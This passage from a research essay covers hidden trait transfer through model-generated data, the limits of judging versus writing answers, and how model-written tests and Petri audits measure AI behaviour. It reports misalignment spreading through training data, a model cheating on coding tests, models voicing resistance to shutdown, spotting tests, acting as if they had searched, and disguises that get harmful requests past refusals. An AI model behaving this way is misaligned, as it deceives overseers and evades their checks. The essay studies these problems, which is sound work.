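Egan and colleagues tested it only on animal preferences, and they state that the formula always returns some direction, whether or not a trait exists. In alignment data, a teacher's honesty or politeness might also mark every dataset in the same way, so someone still has to work out what the direction does before deciding to remove it.

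### How far does this reach?

Transfer through hidden patterns appears to depend heavily on how the student is trained. Many of the experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them, whose size is called its rank. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of preferences when they trained all the weights in three models.

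Whether a trait appears also depends on the system prompt. After training with Qwen's standard system prompt, Nief and colleagues' student named wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when tested with the same prompt. Without a system prompt, it did so in 13 per cent, against 9 per cent before any training. A trait that depends this much on one prompt might never appear in use, but a test with a different prompt could also miss it.

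These results make hidden transfer look less threatening than the first reports did, but they don't settle the most worrying case, the transfer of misalignment. The misalignment experiments used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose procedure is unpublished, and both studies of full training used harmless preferences. A developer who trains all the weights has less reason to worry that a preference for owls will transfer, and probably less reason to worry that misalignment will, but these studies didn't test misalignment under full training.

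Published examples may also make trait transfer look stronger than it is. *Measuring Subliminal Trait Transfer with Confusion Matrices* warns that experimenters may be tempted to focus on the traits that transferred, and that training on any data shifts a model's favourites somewhat. In the original study, a preference for sequoias transferred to GPT-4.1 nano through numbers but not through code.

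Evidence on transfer between model families is mixed, partly because researchers use the same name for different things. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025), researchers told Gemma 3 12B to work a love of Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Stalin or Ronald Reagan into short answers to ordinary requests. About a hundred word filters per subject removed open references. GPT-5-mini, which had been told the subject and how the answers were produced, then rated each answer three times, and the researchers discarded any answer it scored above zero. Models from the Qwen and OLMo families trained on the remaining answers still came to favour the subject or something close to it. Some models trained on the Stalin data preferred Lenin, and some trained on the Catholicism data preferred Eastern Orthodoxy.

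The researchers acknowledge that this isn't strictly subliminal. The New York answers, for instance, kept recommending public transport as a solution to climate change. One commenter argued that associations of this kind exist in the real world, so any model can learn from them, while the patterns in number sequences exist only inside one model. The distinction seems right, and it affects what a developer can do, because a strong reader has some chance of spotting real associations. A commenter gave Claude Opus 4.5 the post with the subjects blanked out, along with 1,000 examples from each dataset, and it identified some of the subjects but missed Catholicism and Reagan. In a harder test, the researchers had told Claude only that someone might have tampered with the data, and it got one of three right.

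For alignment data, this visible kind of transfer is probably the greater risk, because it doesn't need shared weights and the data consists of long answers full of tone, emphasis and reasons.

### Good intent gets through too

The theorem holds whether or not the teacher changed for the worse. Blank and colleagues steered teachers towards happiness or conciseness, and students trained on the teachers' number sequences shifted the same way in ordinary conversation. The method that made GPT-4o-mini cheat is a form of prompt removal. Anthropic used prompt removal with a good instruction, and it cut misbehaviour far more than filtering alone did.

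Azarbal has since worked on a version for reinforcement learning called recontextualization. The model answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and training then reinforces that answer as a response to a more permissive prompt. The model learns to behave well even when the prompt permits misbehaviour.

A developer who samples from a model is therefore choosing an author, even if a filter then selects which samples to keep. The instruction given to the model can improve or spoil parts of an answer that no judge checks. Neither effect is guaranteed, since Anthropic's advice data barely helped until a model rewrote it.

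### Keeping track of where data came from

Developers need a record of where their data came from, since a bad source may not be detectable in the finished text. Cloud and colleagues recommend tracking the origins of both data and models, and Gisler and colleagues suggest that such tracking, along with direct tests of the generator, may work where inspecting the content doesn't. A useful record would include the generator's exact version and training data, every instruction it was given, especially the deleted ones, and any model that later rewrote or selected the answers. A human-written dataset needs the same record if contractors used a chatbot to polish their drafts.

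The record should also include the acceptance rate, because a generator with bad tendencies may fail the filter more often. In the school maths experiment, the filter rejected 56 per cent of the reasoning from the misaligned teacher, but only 12 and 23 per cent from the two well-behaved teachers that had also trained on code. A developer who saved only the accepted examples would have lost this warning.

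Developers should test the generator on more than the task it performs. The misaligned teacher's number sequences looked harmless, but a few open questions would have revealed its misalignment. The tests should also use the same added instruction as the data, since the instruction is part of what the student learns from. For the programming problems, developers would have checked how often GPT-4o-mini cheated when instructed to pass the tests. The rate was 28 per cent, which is a good reason to change the instruction before sampling any data. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could still pass, so Cloud and colleagues also want developers to monitor the model's internals.

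Using a generator from another family would block most of the hidden patterns, but not the visible ones. It may also lower quality, because models often learn better from answers close to their own style. If the generator must share the student's base model, a developer can train one student on the generator's data and another on data from a neutral copy of the generator, then give both students the same behavioural tests. Any difference between the students comes from the generator's instruction or extra training, even if nobody can find a trace of either in the text.

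## When is judging an answer weaker supervision than writing one?

Generate-and-filter depends on a person or model that can tell good answers from bad. Developers rely on it because judging an answer usually takes less skill than writing one. This is true of proofs and many puzzles but less so of facts, and it often fails when flaws are hidden or experts disagree about what is good. Some training methods also amplify a judge's mistakes.

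### The argument that judging is easier

The best-known defence of supervising by judging is Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), a post about OpenAI's plans. Leike wanted AI systems to do most alignment research while people judged the results. If judging work is easier than producing it, a person can supervise a system about as capable as they are. With AI assistants to help them judge, people could then supervise harder work. Leike expects this to go far enough to supervise a lot of alignment research, but not to continue indefinitely.

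The evidence that judging is easier than producing is mostly everyday experience. Football fans can tell who is playing well without being able to play, and buyers can compare phones that they couldn't build. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* adds that a team of engineers needs years to write a site like Instagram, but checking whether it works is quick.

Leike also cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes at least 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet separate committees agreed on 77 per cent of decisions to accept or reject. That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5 per cent of the time.

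Leike also lists exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. A malicious system could plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this trick would miss it. If code is too dangerous to run, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding a deliberately hidden flaw.

### Hidden flaws and unclear standards

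Critics think these exceptions are common. Sudoku is a biased example because it belongs to a class of problems defined by how easy their solutions are to check. Other problems are harder to check than to solve. For example, it is easy to write a program that stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no general procedure can determine whether any given program will stop.

The laundry's maintenance log has the same asymmetry. An owner who knows the state of the valve can easily write a true entry, but an inspector who sees only the log can't tell whether "Valve serviced, no issues" is true. Similarly, someone writing a training example can keep to facts they know, while a judge has to assess whatever claims the generator produces.

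Defenders have two main replies. First, a supervisor can reject any program that won't obviously halt, and ask for a simpler one. Second, a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, so a second model can look for flaws while a person checks its claims. Critics answer that confirming some flaws doesn't prove that none remain, and that people rarely realize they have missed one. Defenders respond that, in software at least, anyone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in.

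The replies are most convincing when a demonstration like that is possible. No such demonstration can show that a piece of advice leaves something out. Rejecting everything unclear would also remove many of the hard cases from a dataset.

### How much better are models at judging than producing?

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model gains by filtering its own answers. For a generator $f$ and a judge $g$, they define the generation-verification gap as

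$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J(f_g) - J(f)$$

where $J$ is the average score and $f_g$ is what remains of the generator's answers after the judge has filtered them. They sampled 128 answers to each question from pretrained models, usually with the same model as the judge.

| Task | Model | Accuracy before filtering | Gain from its own filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | Qwen2 72B | 41.5% | 0.3 points at most |
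| Four-by-four sudoku | Qwen2 7B | 2.1% | None |
| Four-by-four sudoku | Qwen2 72B | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

Filtering hardly helped with trivia, probably because a model needs the same knowledge to check an answer as to give it. Checking a sudoku grid only means looking for repeated numbers, yet while the largest models improved greatly, most gained nothing. So even when a task is easy to check in principle, filtering needs a judge that can do the checking. On school maths, two or three rounds of filtering and retraining reduced the gap almost to zero.

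Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a larger advantage for judging. They taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, and could still recognise it for longer when they trained on other material. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern with real facts that get moderate coverage, such as old basketball scores. Different tests may partly explain why this result differs from the trivia result. Davidson and colleagues gave the models a right or wrong answer to judge, while Song and colleagues measured what a model gained by sorting its own attempts.

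Davidson and colleagues then changed each fact and trained the models on the new version. The models gave the new answer when asked, but as judges they accepted both the new answer and the old one. If the same holds for company policies, a judge trained on a revised policy might still accept answers that follow the old one. Its training data would need to include examples that reject the old policy.

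Mathematics is more favourable to judging. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports larger gains from checking on logic and mathematics than on factual recall. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to very difficult problems step by step, and the share of steps they judged accurately was consistently higher than the share they had got right. Approving every step would only have matched the share they had got right, so the models showed some ability to tell right steps from wrong ones, at least where most steps were right. Where most were wrong, rejecting every step would also have beaten that share.

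### How well does a check match the aim?

According to *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), an ideal check is accurate, takes much less effort than producing an answer, and keeps working when a generator is trained to exploit it. Such checks exist only where there are formal rules, as in proofs, running code and games. Human raters, reward models and AI judges all stop working if a generator is trained against them hard enough.

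A weak judge can sometimes make up for its errors with more samples. If true quality and the judge's score both follow normal distributions with correlation $\rho$, picking the highest score from $n$ answers improves true quality by

$$\rho \; \mathbb{E}[\text{max}_n]$$

standard deviations, where $\mathbb{E}[\text{max}_n]$ is the gain with a perfect judge. With $\rho = 0.5$, a judge needs about 270 answers to match what a perfect judge achieves with eight. As with the earlier calculation about noisy scores, this fails if the judge badly overrates unusual answers.

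Tasks differ in how much a judge can see:

| Task | What a judge can check | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Every step, using software | It may prove something other than what the developer wanted |
| Code with good tests | What the program does in the tests | Behaviour the tests don't cover, including hidden security flaws |
| Factual answer | Agreement with a source or the judge's memory | The source or the memory may be out of date |
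| Advice | Tone, honesty and obvious mistakes | Something important may be missing |
| Ethical conduct | What the model did | Its reasons, and what it would do with more to gain |
| Research proposal | Whether experts like it | Whether the research would be worth doing |

Someone judging advice almost never learns how it turned out, so nothing corrects a judge who approves advice about a boiler that leaves out a safety warning. Someone writing an answer may know no more than the judge, but at least has to consider what the boiler's owner should do first.

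Some ethical conduct is easy to check, such as whether an email agent sent a threat. It is harder to judge whether the agent had good reasons for not sending one. A judge may also share a blind spot with the generator, as Anthropic suspected of the preference model it used to filter dilemmas.

### Judging research proposals

Research taste, the ability to tell which projects are worth doing, is an especially hard case because even experts often disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) turned expert opinions into a test for models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They worked alone at first, then discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

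Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53 per cent of the time, hardly more than chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49 per cent afterwards. Agreement reached 68 per cent only for judgements made after discussion in which a researcher reported strong confidence.

Baig and colleagues built the test from these confident judgements. They kept only pairs with scores at least two points apart and limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimated that other researchers would agree with the labels 77 per cent of the time, but this estimate is for pairs chosen for being clear. A developer who asked experts to filter a whole batch of proposals would also get many less clear judgements, for which the figure was 53 per cent.

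Researchers can also agree without being accurate. If two researchers each pick the better proposal with probability $a$ and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$. Agreement of 53 per cent would then mean that each is right 62 per cent of the time, and agreement of 77 per cent would mean 87 per cent. But researchers who follow the same fashion or share a blind spot would agree more often without being more accurate, and the test can't detect this because it has no data on outcomes.

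The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60 per cent of the time, and most of the others were close to chance. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way. Models did especially badly when comparing two proposals for the same question, apparently because they favoured the one that answered the question more directly. The models and the researchers had the same instructions not to focus on that.

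Models do much better when they can see results. In Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026), a model chooses experiments on a set problem, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model uses the results to choose the next ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was about 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, reaching the same score in less than half the computing time, though the uncertainty is wide (1.15 to 4.37 times). The tasks also have scores that are easy to measure, which most safety research lacks.

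Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, tested whether models can pick the best of their own ideas. Six models read recent papers and proposed 415 small experiments in sets of five, ranking each set before another agent ran them all. AI judges rated 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. A model's first choice was more likely than a random pick to be the experiment the judges valued most, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the experiment the model had written first. The result is limited by the judges' own taste, but these models were evidently better at producing good ideas than at choosing between them.

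### When both kinds of supervision are flawed

Training on a judge's choices may not improve a model, even when those choices are somewhat informative. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) tests training with unreliable demonstrations and unreliable comparisons, mostly using small models as stand-ins for people working on tasks too hard for them.

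A small model was trained on correct answers to half of the prompts, then wrote demonstrations for the other half, making many mistakes. Another copy learned to choose the better of two answers and supplied the comparisons. A larger model was trained on the flawed demonstrations with SFT, then on the flawed comparisons with DPO. The tasks were school maths, database queries and following instructions safely. The small models had 2 or 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones had 7 or 70 billion.

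The flawed demonstrations worked fairly well. In all four pairings of task and models, the larger model did better than the small model that wrote its training data. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization. As with LIMO, the demonstrations presumably brought out abilities the larger model already had. But the larger model copied some of the mistakes and did much worse than the same model trained on correct answers.

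DPO was supposed to correct those mistakes, but it helped little or not at all and sometimes made the model worse. In the maths experiment, perfect comparisons did improve a model trained on flawed demonstrations, so the quality of the judgements was part of the problem.

Ye and colleagues traced the rest to DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a weak penalty, the model learned to exploit the judge's errors, as in the earlier experiments on selecting too hard. A strong penalty prevented this but also stopped the model from changing enough to unlearn the mistakes in the demonstrations. With unreliable comparisons, only a narrow range of penalties gave any improvement.

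Versions of DPO designed for noisy labels reached at most 35.3 per cent on maths after four rounds, compared with 34.1 per cent for ordinary DPO. Those methods mostly assume that mistakes are random. But a small model can make the same mistake repeatedly on one type of problem, and the larger model can learn it.

Other work is more encouraging about weak judges. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which a weak model was first trained on labelled preferences. Its comparisons, used with DPO, sometimes aligned a stronger model just as well as human labels did. Matching people's preferences may also be easier for a weak model than spotting mistakes in maths, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

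### Using comparisons to repair the demonstrations

The remedy that Ye and colleagues propose, iterative label refinement, uses the same kind of flawed comparisons to change the training data instead of the model. Each round has five steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts from the half it didn't train on, so that it can't simply repeat mistakes it has memorised.
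3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace the demonstration if the judge prefers the new answer, up to a limit of 15 per cent of the dataset, starting with the judge's most confident choices.
5. Train a new model from the original pretrained model on the updated dataset.

Suppose that only the new answer is right for a share $w$ of the prompts, and only the existing demonstration is right for a share $l$. If the judge picks the right one with probability $a$, and every choice takes effect, the share of correct demonstrations changes by

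$$a\,w - (1-a)\,l$$

When $w$ and $l$ are equal, any judge that does better than chance improves the data. The judge is necessary, though, since results got worse on every task when Ye and colleagues replaced demonstrations without using it.

Refinement beat DPO in all four settings. The maths results for the seven-billion-parameter model include a useful control, in which DPO trained on comparisons between new answers and existing demonstrations, as refinement does:

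| How the comparisons were used | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, two new answers | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO, new answer against demonstration | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

The gains are small, but they suggest that the weakness came from both the judgements themselves and how training applied them. In refinement, a wrong choice leaves one bad demonstration in the dataset, whereas in DPO the model can exaggerate whatever the wrong choices have in common. Starting again from the pretrained model also means that old mistakes carry over only through the demonstrations that remain.

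Refinement is itself a form of selection, because the judge chooses between an existing answer and a generated one, and nobody edits either. The result therefore doesn't show that authoring is better than filtering. The experiment also tested only DPO, not RLHF with a separate reward model.

It is also weak evidence about safety. Only 500 of the 10,000 examples in the safe-instruction dataset concerned unsafe requests. On the test's safety questions, GPT-4o compared each answer with the single line "Sorry, I cannot help with that," so a model could win by refusing more gracefully.

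### When nobody can write the answer

Writing is weak supervision when the author can't do the task. Llama 2's annotators could recognise better answers than they could write, and Ye and colleagues found something similar when they repeated their experiment with online workers in a hurry. Some workers had one to two minutes to answer each of 1,000 ordinary requests, and others had up to a minute to compare two answers. One worker, asked to explain a random forest (a machine learning method), described a woodland missing from maps. A worker comparing answers chose a model's correct explanation instead.

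Refinement again worked better than DPO. The results resembled those from the simulations with poor demonstrations but good comparisons, so these people seem to have judged answers better than they wrote them, as Leike's argument predicts. But they were capable of handling the requests and were only short of time. Someone who doesn't understand the subject may be equally bad at judging and writing.

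When no person can do a task, selection may be the only option. If no mathematician can prove a theorem, no one can write the proof as a demonstration, but software can still check a model's attempt. Without such a check, judging gets harder as models improve. Song and colleagues found that a fixed judge added less as the generator got stronger, because the remaining mistakes were harder to spot, and that a weaker judge sometimes added nothing. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) proved that, under common assumptions, refining weak labels leaves an error that an ideal method would avoid. However, their ideal method can take an impractical amount of computation.

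In the hurried-worker experiment, people chose the model's answers less often in the second round. Ye and colleagues suggest that the answers may have become too complex to judge quickly, or that the model wasn't reliably better than the people. They propose combining the two answers when a person and a model are each partly right, instead of choosing one. This would be rewriting, and they haven't tested it.

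## Are tests written by models as good as tests written by people?

When people check test questions one at a time, they rate those written by models nearly as good as those written by people. But a model-written set and a human-written set can give opposite results for the same behaviour in the same model. Models can also often recognise a test, and there is little evidence on whether this depends on who wrote it.

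### How a model wrote 154 tests

Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, used Anthropic's models to write 154 sets of test questions. They first released the work in 2022. The simplest sets ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. To test for a trait such as openness to new experience, they used four steps:

1. Ask a chat model for statements that a person with the trait would agree with and others would not, and sample 5,000. Then sample 5,000 that such a person would disagree with.
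2. Ask a preference model whether the person would agree with each statement.
3. Keep the 500 statements of each kind on which the preference model is most confident.
4. Turn each statement into a yes-or-no question for the model under test.

This is generate-and-filter with an acceptance rate of about 10 per cent. For longer multiple-choice questions, Perez and colleagues wrote ten examples by hand for each behaviour and showed the generator five of them at a time. They kept the best 500 of every 60,000 candidates, or less than 1 per cent.

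Crowdworkers agreed with the answer key for 95.7 per cent of the questions they checked in 133 of the sets, and rated the questions 4.4 out of 5 for relevance. For the multiple-choice tests, Perez and colleagues had other workers write questions from similar instructions. The answer key was right for 93 per cent of the model's questions and 97 per cent of the workers' questions, so the model's rate of labelling errors was more than twice as high. The relevance scores were 4.13 for the model's questions and 4.39 for the workers'.

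The model did best when a researcher spent more time on the process. Winogender is a hand-written test of gender bias with 60 sentences, in which a model fills in a pronoun for someone with a stated occupation. Perez and colleagues spent 40 hours building generation and filtering steps that produced 3,000 similar sentences, or less than a minute of work per sentence. The results agreed with those from the original test but had narrower margins of error. They showed that RLHF made the model's choice of pronoun follow real employment statistics less closely, a trend that 60 sentences were too few to reveal.

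The generated tests also revealed problems that few people had measured. On questions about philosophy and language research, more than 90 per cent of the largest model's answers matched the one its user seemed to favour. More RLHF made models more likely to say they didn't want to be shut down. Perez and colleagues warn that such statements don't show that a model has that desire.

They admit several weaknesses:

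- Questions were worse on subjects the generator understood poorly, such as cryptography.
- Some sets were repetitive, and the filter made this worse by favouring the most typical examples.
- Most questions tested strong versions of a behaviour. A set on honesty might ask about faking an entire maintenance log but never about calling a stuck valve a "routine adjustment".
- The generator sometimes misread the aim. Asked for statements that the philosopher Derek Parfit would reject, it wrote ones that almost anyone would reject, such as support for slavery.

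The same preference model filtered the questions and trained the generator, and preference models of the same kind trained the models under test. If these preference models were wrong about a behaviour, the questions and answers could share the mistake, and the results would still look consistent.

### The same behaviour, opposite results

In 2024, researchers re-examined the multiple-choice questions about risks from advanced AI, such as a desire for power or a willingness to cooperate with other AIs. People wrote roughly a third of the approximately 24,500 questions, which cover 16 categories, and models wrote the rest. The researchers counted how often GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku chose the answer that indicated the behaviour being tested. On average, the rates for human-written and model-written questions differed by 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Haiku. The gap was widest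 for power-seeking, where Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25 per cent of the human-written questions and 88 per cent of the model-written ones.

A developer would conclude from the first set alone that Haiku seldom seeks power, and from the second alone that it nearly always does. Chance can't explain the difference, since the margin of error for a score of 88 per cent on 1,000 questions is about two points. At least one set must be measuring something other than power-seeking, and the developer can't tell which from the scores. If the reassuring set is the faulty one, a developer who relied on it could release a dangerous model.

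The questions also differed in formality, readability and subject. A simple classifier could tell the two kinds of power-seeking question apart 99 per cent of the time using their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each question's meaning. When the researchers generated new questions with a 2024 model, the gap in answers shrank to two or three points, but only after they steered the model towards subjects that people had written about. This suggests that the choice of subject was probably part of the problem.

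Some of the faults were simpler. A few generated items had hints in the answers, such as "(CORRECT)" or "DON'T PICK THIS". Others had no question, or appeared more than ten times. All of the human-written questions but none of the generated ones ended with "Answer:", which could by itself affect how a model replies.

The answer keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking were also completely inverted. If Haiku's 88 per cent came from questions with an inverted key, the correct figure would be 12 per cent, and Haiku would look less power-seeking on the generated questions than on the human ones. The mistake was probably made while preparing the files, after the crowdworkers had checked their sample, so their check couldn't have caught it. They found that 93 per cent of labels were correct on average, but with two of 16 categories inverted, the average couldn't have been above 87.5 per cent.

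### Four measures of a question set

The same researchers proposed four ways to check a set of questions before using it. In the first, a judge scores each question from 1 to 10 for relevance, clarity and a correct answer key, and the developer discards anything below 7. Questions that put the model in a situation score higher than ones that ask what it would prefer.

The judge gave the original generated questions an average score of 8.1, compared with 7.5 for the Anthropic researchers' examples and 7.2 for the crowdworkers' questions. This suggests that human-written questions aren't necessarily the standard to aim for. The judge was an OpenAI model, so it wasn't scoring its own writing, but model judges often score model-written text higher than human text, which may explain part of the ranking.

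The second check, limit testing, is to prompt a model to give the most power-seeking answer it can, and then the least. A good question should get a different answer each time. If the answer doesn't change, the question is confusing, mislabelled or so extreme that the model always refuses, so it can't be used to measure the model's tendencies.

The other two checks measure variety. One compares the range of the embeddings with the whole space they could occupy. The other measures how evenly they vary in different directions:

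$$-\frac{1}{\log d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $d$ is the number of directions and $p_i$ is the share of the total variation that lies in direction $i$. The result is 1 if the questions vary equally in every direction and 0 if they vary in only one. The researchers' improved questions were hardly more varied than the originals on these measures, changing by an average of +2.9 per cent on the first and −1 per cent on the second.

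A test set could pass all four checks and still fail to predict behaviour. Limit testing shows only that a model can give both answers when told to. A model might answer that it would never hide a fault and still write a false log entry when a customer asks for one.

### Searching for questions that reveal something new

Instead of generating questions on a fixed subject, a program can search for subjects that make a useful test. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBencher*, had GPT-4 propose narrow topics and write 50 questions on each. To keep the answers accurate, GPT-4 could consult Wikipedia articles or run calculations in Python, while the model under test could not. GPT-4 then saw how the model had scored on each topic and proposed harder ones. After eight rounds of five topics, the program chose the topic with the highest value of

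$$\text{novelty} + \text{difficulty} + 10 \times \text{separation}$$

Difficulty is the best model's error rate, and separation is how widely the models' scores are spread. Novelty is 1 minus the rank correlation between the models' actual scores and the scores predicted from their results on older benchmarks. Each run of the program costs about $15.

| Subject | Novelty, human-made tests | Novelty, AutoBencher | Best model's errors, human-made tests | Best model's errors, AutoBencher |
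|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.05 | 0.39 | 10.3% | 44.0% |
| Economics | 0.13 | 0.43 | 5.6% | 32.1% |
| Science | 0.22 | 0.39 | 40.0% | 47.5% |
| Languages | 0.24 | 0.57 | 60.6% | 11.3% |
| Mathematics | 0.24 | 0.84 | 38.6% | 51.4% |

Li and colleagues report that novelty rose by 27 points and difficulty by 22, which matches the average of the first three rows. In their results, the language questions were much easier than the human-made ones and the mathematics questions separated the models less well, although they state that the improvements hold in every subject.

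The search found surprising results. In economics, Gemini Pro usually ranked sixth among the models, but it fell to sixteenth on questions about Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford.

A high novelty score can also come from faulty questions, because they too produce rankings that older tests don't predict. Human checkers found errors in about 5 per cent of the answers, a rate similar to that of many human-made datasets. They were checking whether the answer was right, not whether the question fit its topic. One published question, from a set on the probability of dependent events, is about the chance of rolling a 1 and then flipping tails. The answer given, one in twelve, is correct, but the roll and the flip are independent events.

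For safety, AutoBencher searched for kinds of harmful request that models fail to refuse. Models complied with 38 per cent of the requests it found, compared with 28 per cent for HarmBench and 8 per cent for XSTest, two human-made sets. The comparison with XSTest is not very informative, because its makers designed it to detect needless refusals. When an automated attack was added to the HarmBench requests, models complied with 45 per cent, more than for AutoBencher. People judged 98.4 per cent of AutoBencher's requests harmful. Many disguised the harm as research, fiction or a question about history, so the search found effective disguises in addition to topics that models fail to refuse.

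### Auditors that write the test as it runs

Since 2025, much of this work has moved from fixed questions to conversations. In Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, a person writes a seed instruction that describes a situation and the behaviour to look for. An auditor model invents the details, plays the user and simulates any tools while the model under test responds. A judge then scores the transcript. For the boiler case, the seed might tell the auditor to play a laundry owner who asks for routine help with paperwork and mentions the sticking valve only in the fourth message.

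Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a library of 181 seeds. With two auditors and three judges, these give 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores for each model. However, the scores come from only 181 ideas, so none of them would cover a situation that nobody thought of.

People still do much of the writing at this level. Anthropic's researchers spend most of their time thinking of situations, drawing on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. They drop unclear or repetitive ideas and try the rest on a few models, including older ones that misbehave more readily. Then they read the transcripts and revise the seed wherever the auditor did something odd. This work is a form of authoring, as is revising a generator's instructions.

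### Making a generated scene realistic

Auditors often make it obvious that the scenario is a test. They may invent an implausible company, leave an obvious temptation in the first file, or play a user who writes like a language model. Petri 2.0 added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and requests a rewrite if the message looks unrealistic. The researchers also revised the seeds by hand, adding background so that the auditor had less to invent.

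On Claude models, the classifier alone reduced how often models said they were being tested by a median of 37.2 per cent, the revised seeds alone by 21.7 per cent, and both together by 47.3 per cent. But several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic read those transcripts and found that some models had missed the temptation, which the revisions had moved later and surrounded with ordinary material. A lower rate of misbehaviour on a more realistic test can therefore mean that the model didn't notice the opportunity to misbehave.

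Counting how often models mention being tested misses the cases where they suspect a test but don't mention it. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) instead used the realism win rate. A judge sees a test transcript beside a real one and has to pick the real one. The win rate is how often it picks the test, so 50 per cent would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

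Ordinary Petri audits of coding tasks had a win rate of 4.6 per cent. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and code to copy from raised it to 32.8 per cent. With the same help, the win rate stayed near zero for a scene in which the model could prevent its own shutdown. A more detailed, hand-revised seed raised that scene's win rate to 15.0 per cent, and adding the real materials raised it to 19.3 per cent. The situation itself was the main sign that it was a test, and real conversations about harmful subjects also looked like tests to the judge.

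In chat, better wording helped even less. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a model that imitated real users' messages. Using it raised the first message's win rate from 23 to 47 per cent, close to chance, but the full conversations were no more convincing than before. The judge still noticed the harmful subject and how tidily the story developed. Filtering or rewriting single messages can't fix an unrealistic plot.

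Revision seems to improve realism more than generating more attempts does. In another experiment with Petri, the model under test criticised each of the auditor's messages, and the auditor revised it before it went into the conversation. With several rounds of criticism and a choice among the results, the win rate tripled for three of four models, though it stayed below 50 per cent. For two Claude models, the researchers spent a similar amount of computing on longer audits with eight or nine alternative branches. Even the most realistic branch was much less realistic than the revised audits. But the branches revealed more misbehaviour, so a developer who mainly wants to find examples of it may prefer more attempts.

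### Tests from real conversations

Another option is to take prompts from real conversations instead of writing them as tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. The unreleased model wrote the next reply, and graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because the conversations are a random sample of real use, the results estimate how often each problem will occur after release. OpenAI could then check the estimates against the actual rates.

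For problems whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of change 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which were chosen because earlier models had answered them badly. These figures cover only the types of harmful content where a comparison was possible. The method would also have revealed a new fault in GPT-5.1 before release, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something.

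For GPT-5.4, however, the estimates were no better overall than assuming that every problem would be as common as in the previous model. The worst estimate was too low by a factor of 21. The researchers suspect that such errors arose mainly because they generated the replies with a different pipeline from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since corrected. Simulating tools that depend on outside systems also remains difficult.

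Outside researchers can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, but the typical error rises from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Williams and colleagues also caution that a random sample would probably miss rare disasters. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10 per cent chance of including it. Written tests are still necessary for situations like the blackmail scenes, which ordinary users almost never create.

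### Which tests do models recognise?

Williams and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to read transcripts of its own work and decide whether each was a test. For each type of conventional test, it labelled between 98.9 and 100 per cent of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations. For the simulated conversations, the rates on this and two other measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

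The conventional tests included problems that people wrote for AIME, a mathematics competition, so human authorship doesn't disguise a test. GPT-5.2's reasoning suggests that it relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". But no experiment appears to have compared hand-written and generated versions of the same test, so we don't know whether a model's writing is an additional clue. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that tests built from real conversations are much harder to recognise than conventional ones.

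Oversight in general seems to be getting harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, judging by the institute's pre-release tests of models.

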